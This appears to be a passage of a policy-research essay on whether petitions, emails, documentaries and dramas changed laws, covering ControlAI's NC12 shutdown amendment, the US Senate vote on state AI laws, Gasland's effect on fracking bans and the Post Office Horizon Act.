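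ControlAI's request was rated "high", but the wording of the statement gives some reason to disagree. It begins by reporting that scientists and company heads have called extinction from AI a global priority, which a politician can accept without sharing their view. It then warns that superintelligence would endanger national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. Endorsing the warning is a serious commitment, but a Labour MP could sign without opposing her own government's stated policy, whereas backing Zero Hour meant supporting a specific bill.

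### From signatures to an amendment

By May 2026 the House of Lords had held two debates on superintelligence and the risk of extinction, and a committee had approved another debate on advanced AI in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. Such debates put ministers on the record but do not change the law.

The most concrete result was NC12, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that MPs proposed on 18 March 2026. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the group's input, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it.

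The amendment NC12 would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. It defines an emergency as a situation with a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. The minister would also have to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. The Commons had not considered NC12 by 5 May 2026.

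ControlAI helped draft NC12, so its influence on the amendment is much easier to trace than its influence on public opinion. The effect of the 10,000 emails is less clear. They may have helped persuade some co-sponsors that voters cared, but a few staff working with a sympathetic MP could have produced the same amendment without them. A backbench amendment also has little chance of passing unless the government accepts it.

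Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign was a more complete success. After its letter-writing drive, 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons, signed a motion supporting a climate law. The government announced a bill 18 months after the campaign began, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008. Competition between the parties also helped. David Cameron, then the Conservative leader, was courting environmentally minded voters and backed a climate bill too, which gave Labour a reason to act before he could claim the credit.

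### The Senate's vote on state AI laws

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill by one vote. One of its many provisions banned states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025) announced a petition against the ban two weeks before the vote. Consumer Reports and several other groups helped to organise the petition, and the Center for Humane Technology, which later promoted *The AI Doc*, supported it. The campaigners also cited a poll in which more than four in five voters agreed that America "shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade".

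That wording encourages agreement, and the same question included the uncontroversial idea that AI is exciting but risky, so the responses are weak evidence of how many people had heard of the ban or cared about it. The petition is better evidence of active interest, but 60,000 signatures is about one for every 5,700 Americans. The Big Ask got roughly one letter for every 300 people in Britain, and a letter takes more effort than a signature.

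State officials had also opposed the ban. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it in May, and 17 Republican governors did the same in late June. Republican senators had good reason to listen to these governors, who shared their party and, in many cases, their voters. The governors also had their own reason to oppose the ban, since it would have limited their states' powers whatever the public thought about AI.

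Bargaining among Republicans may have mattered most at the end. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was worried about the ban's effect on her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She and Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor in the Senate, agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws, including certain protections for children and performers. A day later she withdrew from the deal and proposed removing the ban altogether.

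Opposition to the ban was probably less solid than the 99 votes suggest. Republicans held 53 seats and Democrats were against the ban, so four Republican defections were enough to defeat it. Once that outcome was clear, the other Republicans gained nothing by voting for an unpopular measure that was going to lose. Cruz himself voted to remove it. It is therefore more useful to ask why the first few Republicans refused to support the ban than why 99 senators voted against it.

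Public pressure is plausibly part of the answer. Steve Bannon, who hosts a podcast popular with President Trump's supporters, campaigned against the ban. If Barberá and colleagues are right that legislators mainly follow their own party's supporters, a few hundred angry calls from Bannon's listeners could have mattered more to a Republican senator than thousands of signatures from Democrats. The episode also fits Culpepper's argument, because a provision buried in a huge budget bill became harder to defend once people noticed it. But voters didn't simply defeat business, because the industry wasn't united. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had publicly opposed the ban.

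Senators' offices may hold evidence that could distinguish between these explanations. Henderson and colleagues found that congressional staff record the messages they receive. Researchers could use these records to check whether calls about the ban rose before or after each Republican came out against it, and whether senators who heard from more constituents did so sooner than those who heard mainly from their governor. Calls that rose only after a senator announced her position could not have caused it.

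The vote left states free to enforce their AI laws. Later that year, Republican leaders in Congress considered adding a similar ban to a defence bill but dropped the idea. In December, President Trump signed an executive order, which did not require the Senate's agreement, telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

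## Two programmes followed by legal change: Gasland and Mr Bates vs The Post Office

Campaigners who hope a film will change the law can point to two programmes about technology. *Gasland* (2010) is an American documentary that criticises fracking, a method of extracting gas. By 2015, more than 240 towns and cities in the region it mainly covered had banned fracking. *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* is a British drama about people convicted because of faulty accounting software. ITV showed it in the first week of January 2024, and less than five months later Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions.

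Researchers could compare American towns that screened *Gasland* with towns that did not. No such comparison is possible for *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a single British drama followed by a single Act, but official letters and ministers' testimony show what the government was doing before the broadcast.

### Burning tap water

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, releases gas from rock by pumping in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure. For *Gasland*, Josh Fox filmed people who lived near gas wells and could set fire to their tap water. The subscription channel HBO broadcast the film in June 2010, and it was nominated for an Oscar early in 2011. Its producers claim that 3 million people saw the premiere and that more than 150,000 attended screenings in 250 cities.

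Vasi, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *No Fracking Way!*, first examined the national debate. Google searches for "Gasland" outnumbered searches for "fracking" in June and July 2010. More than half of the newspaper articles that mentioned fracking in June also mentioned the film. Twitter posts about fracking rose from the previous month by about 6% in the month of the film's broadcast and 9% in the month of its nomination.

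The researchers also checked whether people were discussing the problem shown in the film (polluted water) and a remedy (a ban or moratorium). This table shows words about each topic as a percentage of all words in posts and articles about fracking.

| Words counted | May 2010 | June 2010 (broadcast) | January 2011 | February 2011 (nomination) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Water", Twitter | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
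| "Water", newspapers | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| "Ban" or "moratorium", Twitter | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "Ban" or "moratorium", newspapers | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Discussion on Twitter mostly changed as Vasi and colleagues had predicted, but newspaper coverage mostly did not. The researchers suggest this is because newspapers give both sides equal space. But newspapers presumably did that in May too, so this practice can't easily explain why they mentioned water less in June. Perhaps articles about a new film focused more on the film itself.

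Two dates are also too few to separate the effect of *Gasland* from that of other news. In June 2010 a BP oil well was still leaking into the Gulf of Mexico, which gave people another reason to look up the dangers of drilling.

### Whether screenings led to protests

The local evidence is better. Vasi and colleagues followed 3,322 towns and cities in Pennsylvania, New York, Ohio and West Virginia, the states around a gas-bearing rock formation called the Marcellus Shale. Fox gave them a list of screenings. They took anti-fracking events from a protest group's online calendar, and bans mainly from the records of Food & Water Watch, a campaign group. For every town and every day from 29 July 2010 to 31 May 2013, they recorded whether an event took place, then estimated a model that in simplified form is:

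**rate of events = usual rate × e^(0.375 × recent screening + effects of other factors)**

"Recent screening" is 1 if somebody had shown the film within five miles in the previous two months, and 0 otherwise. Since e^0.375 is about 1.45, events were 45% more frequent after a screening. A town that would otherwise have held two meetings or protests in those two months would have held about three. Allowing for chance, the increase could be from 20% to 77%.

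Over four months, the average increase was only 19%. That is roughly what we would expect if the whole effect came in the first two months. An organiser who waits until the autumn to call people who saw a film in the spring may therefore be too late.

Events were about 14 times as frequent as usual on the day of a screening. However, the researchers counted any gathering to organise opposition, including a debate in a library, so they may have counted some screenings as protests. The estimates that leave out the screening day are therefore more useful.

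Towns with angry residents might both show the film and hold protests, even if the film had no effect. To try to rule this out, Vasi and colleagues compared towns that had already held the same number of events, such as those waiting for their third. They adjusted for population, income, unemployment, voting, non-profit groups, gas wells and known cases of water contamination. They also matched towns that had screenings with similar towns that didn't, and still found an effect in the following two months.

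These adjustments can't remove all the selection bias. Most of the figures describe a town only once or once a year, so they would miss residents who started organising in March, showed the film in April and marched in May as planned. Vasi and colleagues think activists probably helped organise the screenings, because large commercial cinemas did not show the film. Council members in New York and Pittsburgh organised some of the screenings. Towns with experienced activists may also have been more likely to list their events on the protest group's calendar. The true effect is therefore probably smaller than 45%, though zero would be surprising.

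### From protests to bans

Towns with more screenings nearby were also more likely to ban fracking. This link stopped being statistically significant once Vasi and colleagues added protests to their model, so they concluded that the screenings worked indirectly, by encouraging protests that then influenced councils.

The estimates support that conclusion only weakly. Controlling for protests reduced the estimate for screenings by about a fifth, from 0.63 to 0.51, and the lower figure narrowly missed statistical significance. If screenings had worked entirely through protests, the estimate should have fallen close to zero. Some councillors may have watched the film themselves, or towns already likely to ban fracking may have been keener to show it.

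Councils were also more likely to pass bans in towns that were richer, had lower unemployment or had neighbours that had already passed one. Bans were more likely where there were more non-profit groups overall, but the number of environmental groups made no detectable difference. A choir or a parents' association may have helped organisers as much as another green group, as churches helped the Montgomery bus boycott. Towns in New York also gave up less by passing a ban, since a statewide moratorium already overrode local drilling permits.

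### The Post Office scandal before the drama

The Post Office belongs to the British government, but independent sub-postmasters run most of its branches. From 1999 it gave them an accounting system called Horizon, which sometimes showed money missing when none was. The Post Office held the sub-postmasters responsible and prosecuted more than 730 people between 2000 and 2014. Some went to prison, and several killed themselves. The government later estimated 983 convictions, including cases that other authorities brought.

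Much of this was public long before 2024, according to *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill*, a briefing for the House of Lords (Evennett, 2024). The magazine Computer Weekly published sub-postmasters' stories in May 2009. The Justice for Sub-postmasters Alliance, a campaign group whose main figure was Alan Bates, began the same year. In 2013, an accountancy firm that the Post Office had brought in reported faults in Horizon.

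A group of 555 claimants then took the Post Office to the High Court, which ruled in December 2019 that the original system had bugs and was not robust enough. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions. A public inquiry began in 2020, and the government made it a statutory inquiry in June 2021.

By the end of 2023, campaigners had largely won the argument about what had happened, but most of the convictions still stood. The Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Post Office convictions* (2023) reported 91 overturned by late September, and the Horizon Compensation Advisory Board's *Post Office Convictions* (2023) reported 93 eleven weeks later. At the average rate since the first successful appeals in December 2020, overturning the remaining 800 or so would have taken about 26 years.

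The board, which advised the government on compensation, attributed the delay partly to the Post Office having lost or destroyed evidence and partly to many victims distrusting the authorities too much to appeal. In *England*, a chapter on miscarriages of justice, Roach (2025) also criticises the Court of Appeal's restrictive approach to overturning convictions. In a letter sent 18 days before the drama began, the board asked the government to overturn all of the more than 900 convictions, even though this would clear a few guilty people.

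### What changed in January 2024

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 December 2023 | The advisory board asks the government to overturn all the convictions |
| 19 December 2023 | Kevin Hollinrake, the minister responsible, tells the Commons he has already asked for legal advice |
| 1–4 January 2024 | ITV broadcasts the four episodes |
| The following days | More than a million people sign a petition about the former head of the Post Office |
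| 10 January 2024 | Prime minister Rishi Sunak announces a law to clear the victims |
| 13 March 2024 | The government publishes its bill |
| 24 May 2024 | The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act becomes law |
| 13 June 2024 | A separate Scottish Act becomes law |

The final episode drew 10.32 million viewers within a week, about 15% of the population, according to BBC News' *Post Office drama finale seen by more than 10 million* (2024). The Knowledge's *Mr Bates vs Post Office hits whopping 13.5m* (2024) gives a later audience figure of 13.5 million and reports that 1.2 million people signed the petition. That is about one signature for every 11 viewers, a far higher rate than in most of the campaigns described earlier, but people could sign without having watched. The Conversation's *Post Office scandal* (2024) explains that the petition called for Paula Vennells, the former head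 of the Post Office, to lose a national honour, which she later gave back. The petition did not ask for a change in the law.

The advisory board had already proposed quashing all the convictions, so the drama can't have given the government the idea. Hollinrake also knew about the scandal before the drama aired. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *6 November 2024* (2024) includes an email he sent in July 2020, as an ordinary MP, asking a parliamentary committee to press for proper compensation. He told the inquiry that the Post Office had been his top priority since he became a minister in October 2022.

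His department had not got all the money it wanted, however. In August 2023 the chancellor refused a request from Kemi Badenoch, the business secretary, for funding to improve compensation. Badenoch told the inquiry that the drama turned compensation from "a value-for-money question to a public perception question", according to Magzter's *TV drama changed attitude to Post Office payouts* (2024). ITV News' *Badenoch* (2024) reported that she found it "extremely disappointing" that it took a television series to bring about this change.

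Her account is useful because she was in the government before and after the broadcast. It also suited her, because it put much of the blame on bureaucracy and the Treasury, and ITV also had an interest in reporting it. She was talking about compensation, so her account is less direct evidence about the decision to quash convictions.

The clearest evidence on the convictions is the letter that ministers sent to all MPs on the day of Sunak's announcement. In the UK government's *Addressing the Post Office Horizon Scandal* (2024), they wrote that MPs and the public had been "rightly asking" what the government could do, and cited the advisory board's recommendation. Most plausibly, the drama made ministers act sooner on a proposal they were already considering. Nobody can tell whether they would otherwise have acted in the spring, after the election or never.

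The drama may also have helped ministers to overcome serious objections. The Post Office published a note whose writer disputed the assumption that there had been 700 wrongful convictions. The chair of the Commons Justice Committee called it "most undesirable" for Parliament to overturn convictions that courts had reached in good faith. Hollinrake agreed, but said that doing so was the least bad option.

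The approaching general election also had some influence on the timing. According to the UK Parliament's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill completes passage through Parliament* (2024), members rushed the last stages through because the bill would have lapsed when Parliament dissolved on 30 May.

Publicity can also direct a minister's attention to the people it makes famous. On 5 February 2024 Hollinrake's office asked officials how they had calculated Alan Bates's compensation. Hollinrake thought that even £50,000 a year for 18 years, plus interest, came to far more than the offer. He told the inquiry that he looked into individual claims where necessary, so he might have asked about Bates's claim even without the drama.

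The drama was about Horizon, and the Act did not cover people convicted in cases involving Capture, an older Post Office system. Five months after the Act passed, the Horizon Compensation Advisory Board was still writing to ministers about those convictions (*Post Office Convictions*, 2024). The difference could show how much a famous drama helps, but investigators also knew much less about Capture, and no court had ruled on it as the High Court had on Horizon.

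### Which of these conditions AI campaigns have

| Condition | *Gasland* | *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* | AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victims | People living near gas wells | Sub-postmasters with names and court records | Yes for deepfakes and job losses, no for extinction |
| A specific remedy | A town ban | Quash the convictions and pay the victims | Sometimes |
| Existing organisations | Local groups and non-profits | A campaign from 2009, MPs and an official board | Yes nationally, fewer locally |
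| Organised opponents | The gas industry | The Post Office, already discredited in court | AI companies, though divided |
| Level of government | Towns and cities | National parliaments | Mostly national and international |

AI-risk media can easily show victims of harms that have already happened. A film about human extinction has no victims to show, so it has to rely on experts, scenarios or smaller incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. If it uses an incident, viewers have to accept that it is a sign of something much worse. The audience for *Mr Bates* didn't have to make that inference, because the people the drama portrayed had already lost their money or gone to prison.

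A court had also settled the main facts about Horizon, but no court can rule on whether a future AI system will escape human control. *Gasland* is the more encouraging precedent, because towns banned fracking even though, as Vasi and colleagues note, no conclusive research had shown it to be dangerous. However, a council takes a fairly limited risk when it turns away gas wells, while a government that halts AI development could give up medical advances and, many Americans fear, fall behind China.

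Some AI campaigns have a specific remedy, such as the emergency shutdown power in NC12 or the removal of the ban on state AI laws. A demand like "Make superintelligence safe" is much harder to put to a vote. The 2024 Act is also a limited model for these campaigns, because it corrected a past injustice and set no safety rules for accounting software.

National AI groups already exist and have paid staff, so this condition partly holds. But if the findings on fracking bans apply to AI, a campaign might gain more from the support of churches, unions and parents' groups than from another organisation devoted to AI. There are few chances to test this because councils can't regulate AI training. They can refuse data centres, though, and local votes on those are the closest AI equivalent to the fracking bans.

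Opposition is probably the largest difference from the Post Office case. The Post Office, which the government owned, publicly supported the plan to clear its victims, as did the main parties. The gas industry fought back harder. It helped to promote *Truthland*, which questioned the accuracy of *Gasland*, and another film, *FrackNation*, attacked Fox's evidence and credibility. DeSmog (2015), a campaigning website, reported that a site run by a former employee of an industry group had derided the study by Vasi and colleagues. AI companies have far more money at stake than the Post Office did, and they can spend money on elections as well as films. Campaigners can make use of disagreements among these companies, such as Anthropic's opposition to the ban on state AI laws.

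### The films that changed nothing

Both programmes are famous partly because laws followed them, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. Vasi and colleagues point out that most of the hundreds of political documentaries released each year produce little discussion or activism. They think their results apply only to films that attract wide popular attention. Few people have studied even those films, and Vasi told the University of Iowa that earlier accounts of documentaries' effects on social movements had relied on anecdotes.

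Studying only successes can also make their shared features look more powerful than they are. Suppose laws follow six of 3,000 political documentaries, and all six have identifiable victims, a clear remedy and an existing campaign. If 600 of the other films also have all three features, laws follow only about 1% of the films that have them.

Nearly 15 years before the drama, Computer Weekly covered many of the same injustices in the Horizon scandal, but Parliament did not pass an Act in response. Anyone who starts with a law and looks back for the programme behind it will tend to credit the most recent one and overlook the rest. Researchers could avoid this by listing all the political documentaries of 2026, including *The AI Doc*, before they know which ones a law will follow.
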